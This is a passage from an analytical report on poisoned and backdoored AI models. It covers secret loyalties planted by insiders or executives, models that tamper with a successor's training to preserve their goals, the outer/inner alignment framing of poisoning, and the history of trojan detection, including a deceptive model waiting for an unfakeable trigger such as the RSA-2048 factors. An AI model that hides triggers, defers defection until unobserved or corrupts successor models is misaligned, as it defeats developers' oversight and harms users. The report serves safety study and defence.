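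When a model is poisoned, a person has the bad intent and the model carries out the act. Someone who publishes poisoned web pages may never use the model, so "misuse" is an odd word for this. But their fuller definition of misuse covers a user who modifies a system to cause harm, and they liken it to an older definition of malicious use that includes compromising an AI system. Poisoning could therefore arguably count as misuse as well as misalignment.

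They allow for this, describing the areas as "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". Their example is a misaligned AI that recruits a malicious person to help it steal its own weights. In poisoning, a malicious person recruits the AI instead. For mixed cases, they recommend using the measures from each area that applies.

That advice is sensible, but the measures they describe don't fully cover poisoned models. Their security measures against misuse are meant to prevent the theft of a dangerous model, whereas an attacker who poisons a model wants to insert a behaviour into it. Their first line of defence against misalignment is better oversight and training, and a corrupted training set can undermine both. The second line is to treat the AI as an untrusted insider, restrict its access and monitor what it does. This suits a poisoned model much better because it doesn't depend on how the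 model became untrustworthy.

They write that examining the model is enough to assess misalignment "for specific inputs", whereas misuse can only be judged from the wider setting. When the model has a backdoor, the qualification about inputs matters more than the claim itself, because examining the network on ordinary signs would not reveal the yellow-square backdoor.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides risks into three categories. Misuse covers people who deliberately use AI systems to cause harm, malfunctions cover systems that fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways, and systemic risks come from widespread deployment. By those descriptions, a poisoned model is a tool for misuse to the attacker and a malfunctioning product to its user. The report also warns that its categories overlap. Neither scheme requires a choice between "compromised" and "misaligned", but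 a company organised along these lines might have one team monitoring users for misuse and another looking for misalignment caused by its own training errors, with no one responsible for detecting poisoning.

### Two models with identical weights

Suppose two companies buy sets of road-sign photographs. One buys from a dishonest contractor, who has put stickers on some of the stop signs and labelled them as speed limits. The other buys from an honest contractor whose photographs happen to include the same stickered signs, which a bug in the labelling software mislabels in the same way. The two datasets are identical. If the companies run the same training program with the same random seed, on machines that reproduce every calculation exactly, they get the same weights. Large training runs are not normally this reproducible, as Banerjee and Aarne note, but they could be in principle.

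If $\Theta_1$ and $\Theta_2$ are the two sets of weights, then

$$\Theta_1 = \Theta_2 \;\Rightarrow\; F_{\Theta_1}(x) = F_{\Theta_2}(x) \quad \text{for every input } x$$

so no question put to the networks and no inspection of their weights can tell them apart. Yet one of them is compromised and the other isn't.

A poisoned model can be both hacked and misaligned, contrary to the common idea that it is "only hacked". If misalignment depends on what a model is disposed to do, then either both networks are misaligned or neither is. Calling only the accidental one misaligned means defining misalignment by a model's history, and we would then have to investigate that history before saying whether the model's behaviour was a problem. Testing a model also cannot prove that it was attacked, because that proof has to come from outside the model.

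The poisoned network is more dangerous than the accidental one because the dishonest contractor knows what triggers it. Suppose each network processes ten million signs a day, and one in a billion has the sticker on it by chance. The accidental backdoor will go off about once every hundred days, while the contractor can print stickers and set off the other whenever he likes. This difference matters to anyone estimating the risk, but it comes from what people know, not from the networks themselves. If a stranger noticed the fault in the accidental network, its owner would have the same problem.

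A subtler objection is that misalignment isn't simply a property of the weights either, because it depends on what somebody intends. An assistant that steers every shopper to one supplier is doing its job on that supplier's own website, but is misaligned if an independent adviser runs it. Shah and colleagues describe the sources of misalignment as properties of the AI system itself, as opposed to its setting, which is right only once it is clear whose intentions count. The objection doesn't affect the road-sign example, because both companies want a network that reads signs correctly. It matters when people inside one company want different things.

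### An executive with the authority to change the model

Suppose the head of an AI company has the final say over how it trains its models, and he orders an engineer to make the next one loyal to him. If authority means the formal power to give that order, the change was authorized, so the model isn't compromised. If the developer's intentions are those of the person in charge, the model isn't misaligned with the developer either. But something has clearly gone wrong, so at least one of these definitions must be mistaken.

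Banerjee and Aarne's phrase "secret or unauthorized" covers the case, because a modification only has to be one or the other. But companies keep many details of their training secret from competitors without compromising their models. Secrecy compromises a model only when something is hidden from people who are entitled to know it, such as auditors, users and the businesses or agencies that deploy the model. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues argue that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with overt loyalties, such as one written into a company's published rules for its model, and reserve technical solutions for hidden ones.

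The alternative is to read authority more narrowly. A company treasurer has the power to sign cheques, but a treasurer who secretly signs a large one to himself has stolen the money, because the company gave him that power for its own purposes. Likewise, the executive exceeded his authority and the model is compromised. This seems the better reading, since it explains what the executive was hiding and matches how people ordinarily judge those who hold power on behalf of others. It requires the company to have said what its models are for and who may change them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* accordingly starts its list of remedies with rules for the legitimate use of AI, followed by alignment audits and information security to enforce them, and then greater transparency and a wider distribution of decision-making power.

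Whether the model is misaligned is easier to judge. This report defines misalignment relative to the intentions of legitimate users as well as developers, so a model that secretly works against its users is misaligned regardless of what the executive wanted. Shah and colleagues refer only to the developer's intent, so under their definition one would first have to decide whether the executive's wishes count as the company's.

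Whether a poisoned model is called compromised or misaligned, the usual methods work badly when a senior leader is responsible. Banerjee and Aarne observe that senior leaders can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. A log that would expose an intruder might show only a properly approved change. They add that organisations already blur the line between editorial standards and enforced loyalty, as when a news network imposes a political line on its staff, so an executive could probably describe what he had done as setting editorial standards.

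A model could also become loyal to the executive by accident, and he could find out and keep quiet. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* considers accidental loyalties less worrying than planted ones, because a chief executive who discovered one would be more likely to report it than to use it in a coup. It still guesses that at least two heads of AI companies would side with the model. If one did, the model would be as useful to him as one he had corrupted on purpose. Yet it would not be compromised, and it would not have a secret loyalty in Kwon and colleagues' sense, because nobody caused the loyalty intentionally. Their definition would cover this case if it also counted loyalties that someone knowingly conceals.

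### A model that poisons its successor

AI companies use their models to write code, and many aim to automate AI research itself. A misaligned model doing this work could tamper with the next model's training to give it the same goals. Banerjee and Aarne therefore list misaligned AI among the possible attackers, alongside nation-states, insiders and terrorist organisations. Forethought does too, and adds that attackers may work together. Banerjee and Aarne think current models probably lack the intelligence, agency and awareness of their situation needed for such an attack. Forethought expects these attacks to become potentially catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research.

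Considering the two models separately mostly resolves whether this is an attack or a failure of alignment. The older model, A, is misaligned, perhaps through an accident of training. The newer model, B, is also misaligned, and it is compromised as well because the company never authorised A to change B's training. The same event is therefore both an attack on B and a result of the failure to align A.

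The case does complicate the division of remedies. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* says that securing the pipeline can't prevent accidental misalignment, because nothing comes in from outside. This holds for A, but B's problem comes from an unauthorised edit that access controls might block. So security measures could still stop misalignment from spreading once it has arisen.

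B is harder to classify if A has legitimate access to B's training data. Developers often ask one model to write training examples for another. If A deliberately slants the examples to pass on its goals, it has abused its access, much as the executive did. But B might also pick up A's traits through subliminal learning, without A trying to pass them on. That would be an accident with an unreliable supplier, not an attack. The company's logs would look the same in both cases, because A had permission to write the data. Investigators would have to find out what A was disposed to do to determine whether it attacked B, so classifying B by cause depends on classifying A by state.

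Punishment also works differently on this kind of attacker. Banerjee and Aarne list criminal prosecution as the risk for a human insider who is caught, and retraining, modification or decommissioning as the risks for a misaligned AI. A person may decide that the gains aren't worth a prison sentence. But the threat of retraining might encourage a model that acts to preserve its goals to tamper with a successor, because those goals could then survive in the successor.

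People and models may also act together. Forethought describes an insider who plants a password that switches off a model's safety training, then has the model insert a loyalty into later models. In another of its scenarios, a secretly loyal model passes its loyalty to its successor, which does the same, until every model from the company has it. The human act that started this chain of poisoning may by then be years in the past. If nobody kept records from that time, investigators could easily mistake the models for AI that went wrong on its own. A comment below the essay on schemers suggests that an executive and a misaligned model might strike a bargain. The model would serve him while the bargain lasted, but an auditor would find no loyalty to him in its weights.

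### Does the label matter?

The simplest position is that a poisoned model is both compromised and misaligned, so arguing over which term applies is a waste of time. Someone whose leg is broken in an assault is both injured and the victim of a crime, and the doctor and the police don't need to agree on one description. This position is correct but incomplete. The example of the identical networks supports it, but it doesn't resolve the case of the executive, where the question is what counts as authority and saying "both" assumes an answer.

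People who object to using only one label usually argue that it makes people neglect part of the problem. Calling a model compromised draws attention to the break-in, so a security team may shut out the intruder and consider the matter closed, even though the model still has the behaviour and may since have produced training data for other models. A company that thinks only about compromise will also miss loyalties that arise by accident, which is why the essay on schemers recommends auditing the trained model even when the pipeline is secure.

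Calling a poisoned model misaligned hides that it may be doing exactly what somebody wanted. A secretly loyal model could be very well aligned with its principal rather than its users. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that highly capable AI that does what people want creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk. Their concern applies strongly to planted loyalties, because an attacker who wants a dependable model has to give it a particular goal and be confident that it took hold, which is itself an alignment problem. If alignment is very hard, the attacker may end up with a model that serves neither the attacker nor the users. The best reason not to treat poisoning as just another source of misalignment is therefore that progress on alignment would help attackers as well as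 developers, unless developers also protect the training pipeline.

The difficulty might deter some attackers, but probably not all. The essay on schemers supposes that many attackers would accept a 90% chance of losing control of the AI for a 10% chance of a loyal superintelligence.

The label can also affect who investigates and what evidence they keep. Suppose a company notices that its assistant favours a particular supplier. If managers call this misalignment, the model team will probably try to train the bias out, and may not keep the faulty version or look into who supplied the data. If they call it a compromise, the security team will preserve the logs, suspend accounts and check whether the same person touched other models. But the security team might restore an earlier copy of the weights without realising that the poison came from web text collected before that copy was made.

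This argument is sound, but it is about what to investigate first, not whether the model is compromised or misaligned. Stored weights stay the same, while logs expire, contractors leave and web pages change. So a company that doesn't yet know the cause should begin as if it had been attacked, because it can still conclude later that the cause was an accident, but it can't recover deleted records. According to the essay on schemers, a model's loyalty to an employee that looked like an ordinary quirk would justify further investigation of the model but not of the employee, and it would be even less incriminating if the employee's name appeared often in the training data.

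Developers have to record much of the evidence before anyone suspects a problem. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that they record the source address and date of web text, the model that wrote each synthetic example, every change to a dataset, and who approved a release and what behaviour they intended. The record of intended behaviour would help in the executive's case, because it would be written before any dispute about what the company wanted. They also suggest saving the weights, random seeds and batch of data at every training step, but expect that storing so much would be impractical without further research. Forethought warns that defenders may need a record of all the training data, in which case companies would have to start building the system for it well before the risk appears.

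## Is poisoning a failure of outer or of inner alignment?

Alignment researchers commonly divide misalignment into outer failures, in which developers trained the model on the wrong objective, and inner failures, in which they trained it on the right objective but it learned something else. A model trained on data that someone tampered with can count as either kind, depending on what one takes the objective to be, and some backdoors are inserted without any training objective.

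### From the programmers' goal to the model's

The terms "outer alignment" and "inner alignment" come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors. Programmers begin with a goal for the model, which may exist only in their heads. To train the model, they need something a computer can calculate, such as a loss or a reward, which the paper calls the base objective. Training may produce a model that is itself an optimiser, and whatever that model optimises for is its mesa-objective. Outer alignment means closing the gap between the programmers' goal and the base objective, and inner alignment means closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective.

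The paper gives a toy example of an inner failure. An agent in a maze earns a reward for reaching a door, and every door in training is red, so reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward. In a later maze with blue doors and red objects, the agent might head for either. If it heads for the red objects, its objective matched the reward in training but not elsewhere, which the paper calls pseudo-alignment.

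Strictly, only optimisers can have an inner alignment problem. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle without searching for ways to do so, and image classifiers generally do not search either. The road-sign network with the sticker backdoor therefore has no mesa-objective that could be wrong. Hubinger's *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology* (2020) reserves "inner alignment" for optimisers and calls the wider problem "objective robustness". This concerns the objective that a model appears to pursue, judging by its behaviour, whether or not the model searches for anything. Others use "inner" for both problems, and a simple backdoor could only be an inner failure in that looser sense.

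### Fifty bad examples in ten thousand

Suppose a company fine-tunes a coding assistant on 10,000 examples, each consisting of a request and a good program. A dishonest supplier has slipped in 50 examples in which the request mentions a certain customer and the program has a security flaw. The training software averages the loss over all the examples, so it computes

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.995\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + 0.005\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{poison}}$$

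and the company doesn't know that the second term exists. Now compare three models that training might produce. Assume, to keep the numbers simple, that a model's loss is 0.4 on examples that match its habits and 2.4 on examples that go against them.

| Model | Loss on clean examples | Loss on poisoned examples | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always writes secure code | 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.410 |
| Writes flawed code only for that customer | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.400 |
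| Always writes flawed code | 2.4 | 0.4 | 2.390 |

The backdoored model has the lowest total loss. Even if learning the backdoor made it slightly worse at everything else, its total would stay below the honest model's as long as its clean loss rose by less than about 0.01. This is an outer alignment failure because the model fits the objective that the computer calculated, but that objective differed from what the company wanted.

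The developers, however, believed that every example showed good code, so they thought their objective was the clean term alone. On that term the honest model and the backdoored one tie at 0.4. The backdoored model then goes wrong on a kind of request that the clean data never covered, just as the maze agent went wrong when the doors changed colour. An auditor who had the finished model and the clean data, but did not know about the 50 examples, would reasonably diagnose an inner failure.

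Each diagnosis is right about the objective it refers to, and Hubinger's more exact definition of outer alignment does not rule out either one. It says that an objective function is outer aligned if every model that performs perfectly on it, given perfect training and infinite data, has aligned intentions. A commenter asked which distribution the infinite data comes from, and the answer determines whether the objective is outer aligned in this case. If the data keeps coming from the dishonest supplier, a perfect model has the backdoor, so the objective is not outer aligned. If the data comes from an honest source, a perfect model writes secure code, and the same loss function is outer aligned.

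Hubinger replied that the model should give the lowest-loss answer to every input it actually receives, including after release. But nobody has written reference answers for the requests the customer sends after release, so someone has to decide whether the supplier's flawed program or the developers' preferred one would count as lowest-loss. He concedes that when a reward isn't well defined over the whole world, outer alignment "starts breaking down as a concept".

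In *Outer vs inner misalignment*, Richard Ngo suggests classifying a failure by what it would have taken to prevent it. A failure is clearly outer if a few easily corrected training examples had a big effect on the misbehaviour, and clearly inner if the model would have tended towards the misbehaviour under almost any rewards. The 50 examples fit the outer category very well, since removing them would remove the backdoor. Later correction can also take few examples. In a simulation of alignment training, Souly and colleagues significantly weakened a backdoor with 50 to 100 examples, though they did not remove it completely.

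This is the best argument for calling ordinary poisoning an outer failure. It works only if "easily corrected" means that the correction is small, because finding the 50 examples may be very hard. A company that could easily find them would not have trained on them.

The 9,950 clean examples also matter. In the table's column for poisoned examples, the model that writes flawed code for one customer scores the same as the model that always writes flawed code, so the 50 poisoned examples alone don't favor either. The clean examples favor the first, because the second does badly on them.

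Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found this effect in real training, with language models and with an image classifier. A model fine-tuned on a small set of poisoned examples might fail to learn a backdoor, yet the same examples produced a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. They conclude that nobody can reliably infer from individual examples what a model will learn, and that checking examples in isolation can underestimate the danger. A company that tested a suspicious batch by fine-tuning a model on that batch alone could therefore wrongly clear it. The finding also means that the wrong objective is a property of the whole dataset, including the clean examples.

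### Coins at the end of the level

Goal misgeneralisation is the inner alignment failure that most resembles a backdoor. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues produced it in CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent runs from left to right past obstacles and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. In training, they always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level. When they then moved it to random places, the trained agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

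This case differs from an ordinary mistake in setting up training because the reward was correct throughout. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) classifies failures by the quality of the feedback. A failure is outer if the feedback on the training data was incorrect, and inner if the feedback was correct but compatible with several goals and the model learned the wrong one. An inner failure also requires that the model be capable of doing the right thing in the new situation but competently do something else. The poisoned coding assistant would meet the competence requirement, because it writes secure code for everybody else, but it fails the feedback requirement, because 50 of its training examples presented flawed code as the right answer.

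The difference is clearer if we look only at the situations where two goals call for different actions. For an intended goal $g$ and a rival $g'$, let

$$D = \{\,x : g \text{ and } g' \text{ call for different actions in situation } x\,\}$$

In CoinRun, $D$ is the set of levels where the coin isn't at the end. The agent never trained on one, so "get the coin" and "run to the end" earned the same reward. Which one it learned depended on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to learn some solutions more readily than others. For the coding assistant, $D$ is the set of requests that mention the customer. The assistant trained on 50 of these, with answers written by the attacker.

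When Langosco and colleagues instead put the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for the coin. A small share of poisoned data can corrupt a goal for the same reason that this small share improved one. The other 98% of levels are consistent with either goal, so they don't counteract the few that distinguish between them.

A few examples from $D$ aren't always enough, though. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a piece of cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, then let the cheese vary within a larger and larger region around that corner. The agent kept relying on the location until the region was quite large. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that collected apples and picked up shields against monsters. They trained it on short games, in which monsters were almost always present. In longer games it kept collecting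 shields after the monsters had gone, although it had earned rewards for apples but never for shields.

### Ratings, harmless facts and edited weights

An attacker who corrupts human ratings makes the reward model give high scores to the wrong behavior. Reese and colleagues describe an attack of this kind that plants a trigger like a "universal sudo command", named after the command that gives users of some operating systems full control. For the language model, this is clearly an outer failure. But the reward model is also a trained network, and it learned to predict ratings that the developers wrongly thought were honest, so the question about the coding assistant also applies to the reward model.

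A failure can be hard to classify even when the ratings are honest. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, which gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store although OpenAI had trained it to be helpful, truthful and harmless. They suggest that the training questions were mostly innocuous, so that "be informative" and "be informative unless it does harm" earned the same ratings. That would make the failure an inner one. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first during training, so they might have preferred the harmful answer, which would make the failure an outer one. One of the model's developers guessed that raters had disagreed with one another on such questions. Shah and colleagues leave the case open. If some raters had been dishonest, an investigator would have needed the individual ratings to begin classifying the failure.

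An intruder might also rewrite the software that computes rewards. Writers on alignment have mostly considered the case where the model itself does this, and they disagree on how to classify it. Ngo thinks neither "outer" nor "inner" quite fits a model that learns to hack its own reward, and puts it in a third category, tampering. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes reward tampering as a possible kind of goal misgeneralisation. When the intruder is human, the model may have no part in the tampering and merely receive wrong rewards, so the outer label fits better.

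Data that is harmless piece by piece is a harder case because the criteria disagree. In the experiment with facts about Adolf Hitler, no single answer was objectionable, and the problem came from how the model generalised. The same difficulty arises with the "clean-label" attacks described in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025), in which the poisoned examples keep their correct labels. For instance, an attacker could put stickers only on genuine speed-limit signs. Every label would be correct, but the network might still come to associate the sticker with speed limits.

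By Shah and colleagues' criterion these look like inner failures, since the model learned an unwanted lesson from correct feedback. By Ngo's criterion they look like outer failures, since removing a small part of the data would have prevented them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* allows for a goal that is badly specified and also generalises badly, but describing these cases as both kinds of failure would obscure who did what. The attacker specified nothing false and relied on the model's inductive bias to produce the backdoor, just as Langosco and colleagues relied on it when they put every coin at the end of the level.

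The distinction between outer and inner misalignment breaks down when an attacker edits a model's weights directly. Suppose a company trains a model on a sound objective, the model learns it perfectly, and an intruder then changes a few neurons in the stored file. There was neither an outer nor an inner gap when training ended. An inner failure is supposed to come from how the model learned, and this backdoor came from an edit made after training. Some definitions would still count it as an inner failure. Shah and colleagues, in one of their formulations, define inner misalignment as a discrepancy between the objective that the designers used and the one that best describes the model's behaviour, which fits the edited model. Ngo's criterion gives a similar result, since no change to the rewards would have prevented the backdoor.

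Some attackers interfere with training without touching the data or the stated objective. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* considers a model whose training is split into stages, each handling part of the network on a different machine. The attacker controls one intermediate stage. In the experiments, including a trigger word in the prompt lowered the model's alignment score from 80% to 6%. The other participants could have checked the dataset and the loss function and found nothing wrong with either, even though the weight updates were wrong.

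### The case against the split

Some alignment researchers think the distinction is a poor guide to training in general. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), Alex Turner criticizes the strategy of expressing what we want as a loss function and training an AI to care only about that. Turner argues that a loss function is a tool for changing a network and doesn't have to represent a goal, just as a chisel doesn't have to look like the statue. A dog trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first reward it for lifting its front paws, even though that isn't the trainer's goal. Turner adds that people don't grow up to value the reward signals in their own brains, so the only values we know to be compatible with human ones arose through what would count as an inner failure under this scheme.

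The argument about loss functions bears directly on how to classify a corrupted AI, while the argument about human values is mostly about how to build a good one. If training is a series of changes to the weights, we can ask what changes the 50 poisoned examples caused. We can ask the same about edited neurons, since editing them also alters the weights. Thinking of training this way also reveals a weakness in the calculation for the coding assistant, which compares finished models by their total loss, although training doesn't choose a model that way. The backdoored model has the lower total whether the supplier adds 50 examples or one, so the calculation alone can't explain why 100 documents failed in Souly and colleagues' experiments and 250 succeeded.

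Turner concedes that the simpler view is often good enough. For example, one can train a chess program simply by rewarding it for winning. He cites Rohin Shah's comparison with physics, in which thinking about what minimises the loss is like Newtonian mechanics, and thinking about individual updates is like quantum mechanics, which is more accurate but harder to reason with. The 10,000-example calculation is Newtonian in this sense. It correctly shows that the training data favours the backdoor and that clean data from elsewhere won't reverse this. Predicting how many examples the attacker needs takes experiments, and Turner's alternative doesn't yet provide the number either.

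Turner also quotes Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, who doesn't think one can look at a system and say which part is outer alignment and which is inner. Christiano mostly uses the terms for a two-step plan in which developers find an objective that captures what people want and then build a system that has internalised it. On this reading, the terms were never meant for diagnosing failures. *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* argues that the confusion goes away once one states how to divide responsibility between the reward function and the training process. A company that counts the choice of data as part of specifying the objective would then call the 50 examples an outer failure, while one that counts data collection as part of the training process would call them an inner failure. Both could be correct about the same poisoned model, because the classification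 depends on how each company divides up its work.

### The altered blueprint

The terms Shah and colleagues use help explain why poisoning is hard to classify. Following earlier work, they distinguish the ideal objective, which is what the designers wish for, from the design objective, which they liken to a blueprint, and the revealed objective, which best describes what the system does. They describe the design objective both as the objective actually used to build the system and as the designers' attempt to express their wishes. Normally these are the same, but after poisoning they differ, because the supplier has changed the objective before it is used to build the system. An outer failure is a design objective that expresses the designers' wishes badly, and an inner failure is a system that departs from its design objective, so neither term describes an objective that someone else has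 altered.

Securing the blueprint must therefore be a separate step in any plan to write a good objective and train a model to learn it. A company could solve outer and inner alignment completely, by writing perfect objectives and having models adopt them faithfully, and still release a backdoored model.

The distinction does help predict which remedies will work. Shah and colleagues suggest guarding against goal misgeneralisation by keeping many models that fit the training data and asking a person to decide whenever the models disagree. In CoinRun, some of those models would run for the coin and others for the end of the level, and the disagreement would reveal the problem. With the coding assistant, every model that fits all 10,000 examples writes flawed code for the customer, so the models agree and nobody gets a warning. The method could still work if the company trained each model on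 data from a different supplier, because only one model would have been trained on the poisoned data.

Shah and colleagues' other main suggestion is more varied training data. This helps against poisoning only if the extra data includes correct answers for the situations in $D$, and a company that doesn't know the trigger has no particular reason to collect examples that mention one customer.

The attacker's own alignment problem also has an outer and an inner part. The supplier had to write examples that expressed the intended behaviour, and the model had to learn that behaviour rather than a similar one. This is fairly easy when the aim is to produce one kind of flaw for one customer. When the aim is to make the model loyal to someone, either step can go wrong. A failed attempt could still leave the model with a lasting disposition that neither the company nor the attacker intended, and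 an auditor who searched only for behaviour that benefits a plausible attacker might overlook it.

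## How did research on neural trojans move from computer security into alignment?

Research on backdoors began among security researchers, who were concerned with attackers. The terms "outer" and "inner" came from alignment researchers, who expected training to go wrong without anyone's interference. Between 2019 and 2023, alignment researchers took up backdoors, along with many of the security researchers' methods, to study that kind of failure.

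### Buying a model from a stranger

In 2013 Arturo Geigel described a "neural network trojan" in the *Journal of Computer Security*, but the subject grew quickly only after two papers in 2017. Gu and colleagues hid the sticker backdoor in a road-sign classifier, and Chen and colleagues planted backdoors through poisoned data. Gu and colleagues worried that organisations had no good way to check a network they had bought or downloaded. Buyers of ordinary software already had this problem, and the word "trojan" was borrowed from software security.

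US intelligence agencies expected to have the same problem. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for them, announced the TrojAI programme to possible contractors in February 2019, the same month OpenAI announced GPT-2. IARPA published its formal call for proposals in May and started work in 2020. According to Reese and colleagues, the aim was to detect whether someone had deliberately altered a model so that a trigger would make it misbehave. One of their examples is a system that monitors a computer network for intruders. An attacker who had poisoned its training data could add the trigger to his own traffic and avoid detection.

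IARPA decided that the programme would inspect finished models and not search for poisoned training data. An agency that gets a model from a vendor or a public site often can't see the training data or process, so it can examine only the weights. Reese and colleagues add that this kind of inspection may show how networks work inside. That possibility later made the programme's methods interesting to people who weren't concerned about vendors.

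In 2022 IARPA extended the programme to more kinds of AI and to the removal of backdoors. Removal would let a buyer keep a model found to have a backdoor instead of rejecting it, provided the repair did little harm to its accuracy. The US standards institute NIST ran a public leaderboard and the programme released its datasets, though Reese and colleagues admit that outside researchers took part less than they had hoped. They defined a trojan as something malicious embedded on purpose, but in their final report they also use the word for the "natural trojans" that models acquire without an attacker.

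### A trigger that nobody can produce

Paul Christiano's best-known example of a hidden condition, also from 2019, does not require an intruder. He was asking whether adversarial training could guarantee good behaviour even in the worst case. In adversarial training, a second system searches for inputs that make a model misbehave, and the developers train the misbehaviour away.

The example uses RSA-2048, a published number $N$ of 617 digits that is the product of two primes. Anyone can check a proposed pair of factors by multiplying them, but nobody could find the pair with the computers of 2019. Suppose a model follows this rule:

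$$F(x) = \begin{cases} \text{harmful} & \text{if } x \text{ contains whole numbers } p, q > 1 \text{ with } pq = N \\ \text{good} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The searching system could have a full description of the rule and still be unable to produce an input that triggers it. The model would therefore pass every test. Years later, somebody with a better computer might publish the factors, and the model would behave harmfully when they appeared in its input.

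Christiano called the example silly, but waiting for a signal like this would be a sensible policy for a deceptive model. Suppose a model seeks power and can't tell whether it is in the real world or in a test. If it acts too early, its developers will retrain it. It could wait for evidence that no developer could fake during training, such as the factors of RSA-2048. More ordinary evidence might also work, since developers can't simulate most of what will happen after a model's release.

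The customer in the road-sign example missed the backdoor because she didn't know to look for a sticker. If an informer had told her, she could have confirmed it in a minute. A tester who knew the rule about RSA-2048 could not confirm it that way, and no dishonest contractor holds the secret either. The RSA-2048 thought experiment showed that a certain kind of testing could fail, but it gave no reason to think that training tends to produce such a rule.

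Christiano proposed getting around this difficulty by letting the searching system describe a type of input, such as "one that contains the factors", without having to produce it. Working out what the model would do with such an input requires looking inside the model. TrojAI was about to start funding research on looking inside models for a different purpose, to detect trojans.

### From security flaw to safety problem

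*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) included backdoors in a general list of safety research problems. It grouped the problems under robustness, monitoring, alignment and the safety of the systems around a model, and placed backdoors under monitoring, in a part on hidden functionality.

The main example in "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" is still a break-in, in which an attacker has trained the face-recognition system on a building's door to admit anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. But the paper singles out as especially important the backdoors that lead an agent into a "coherent and destructive sequence of actions", which is much closer to what alignment researchers fear.

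The paper then discussed hazardous abilities that appear in a model without anyone planting them. It cited simulated organisms that evolved to play dead whenever the experimenter was measuring them, and the Volkswagen cars that cheated on emissions tests. It suggested that a model might become deceptive in a similar way, simply because deception wins approval from the people who rate it. The paper thus discussed hidden behaviours planted by an attacker alongside those that arise without one, and recommended similar research on both.

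Two of the recommendations influenced later work, or at least anticipated it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested implanting hidden functions in models to test whether a detection method finds known flaws. They also called for contests in which researchers play both attackers and auditors, and thought these could support research on hidden functions in general.

The following year, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) made the comparison with deceptive models explicit. A "treacherous turn" is the moment when a deceptive AI that behaved well while it was weak has enough power to stop doing so. The paper calls trojans "a microcosm for studying treacherous turns" because poisoning and weight editing had already produced dangerous, concealed behaviour in AI systems. Those experiments only partly support the comparison, because they proved that a network can hold such behaviour but not that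 it would develop it by itself.

### A contest between hiders and seekers

The Trojan Detection Challenge took place in 2022 as part of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Open Philanthropy, a funder of research on risks from AI, provided the $50,000 in prize money. According to the contest's website (2022), the organisers wanted to learn whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, and they expected that very good detection would require some understanding of what goes on inside a network. They also described neural trojans as the closest modern analogue to a treacherous turn.

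The research question on the website was how hard it is to detect "hidden functionality that is trying to stay hidden". The organisers and contestants had hidden the functionality, and the networks themselves were not trying to do anything. The phrase better fits the future AI the organisers had in mind than the image classifiers they handed out.

Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023), in *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, describe the design. The organisers trained 8,000 small networks that classified handwritten digits, everyday objects or road signs. Contestants in the detection track received networks labelled as clean or backdoored, built a detector from them, and ran it on networks whose labels the organisers had kept secret. The score was

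$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr\big[h(f_{\text{backdoored}}) > h(f_{\text{clean}})\big]$$

where $h$ is the detector's suspicion score for a network, and the two networks are random picks from each kind. Guessing gets 50% and a perfect detector gets 100%.

In two other tracks, every network had a backdoor. Contestants in one track had to name the attacker's target label, and in the other they had to mark where the trigger went in the image. The score for marking was the area shared by the guess and the true trigger, divided by the total area the two covered. In the fourth track, contestants built backdoored networks meant to evade detectors, so lower detection scores were better. For a final round, the organisers used one of the best methods from the fourth track to make 1,000 new networks, half of them backdoored, and contestants tried to identify which.

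| Task | Measure | Best baseline | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the backdoor | AUROC | 73.7% | 99.98% |
| Name the attacker's label | Accuracy | 55.7% | 98.6% |
| Locate the trigger | Overlap | 6.6% | 28.4% |
| Evade detectors (lower is better) | Highest AUROC of three detectors | 73.9% | 49.3% |
| Final round | AUROC | 60.3% | 100.00% |

The evaders did well against existing detectors, but the seekers then caught the evaders' method completely. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that a backdoor that evades known detectors may still be easy for a new one to detect. The scores in the fourth row slightly overstate the evaders' success. Two of the three detectors were fixed, and contestants could push those detectors' scores below 50%, where a defender would do better than chance by reversing the verdict. The organisers hadn't foreseen this, but the winning methods beat the organisers' baseline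 even after accounting for it.

This was good news for defenders, though contestants in the detection track had a thousand labelled examples of the kind of network they would face, which the buyer of a suspicious model does not have. Detection also required much less understanding of the networks than had been hoped. The winning team in that track computed simple summary statistics of each layer's weights and trained a simple model on those. Locating the trigger comes closer to identifying what the network had learned, and even the best team scored only 28.4% on that task.

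*Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023), the contest's page on CodaLab, lists 175 participants for the 2022 detection track and 66 for the evasion track, which involved hiding trojans. The organisers left language models out in 2022 because nobody had yet explored hard-to-detect backdoors in them, but the 2023 edition had a subtrack for large models.

### Breeding the flaw on purpose

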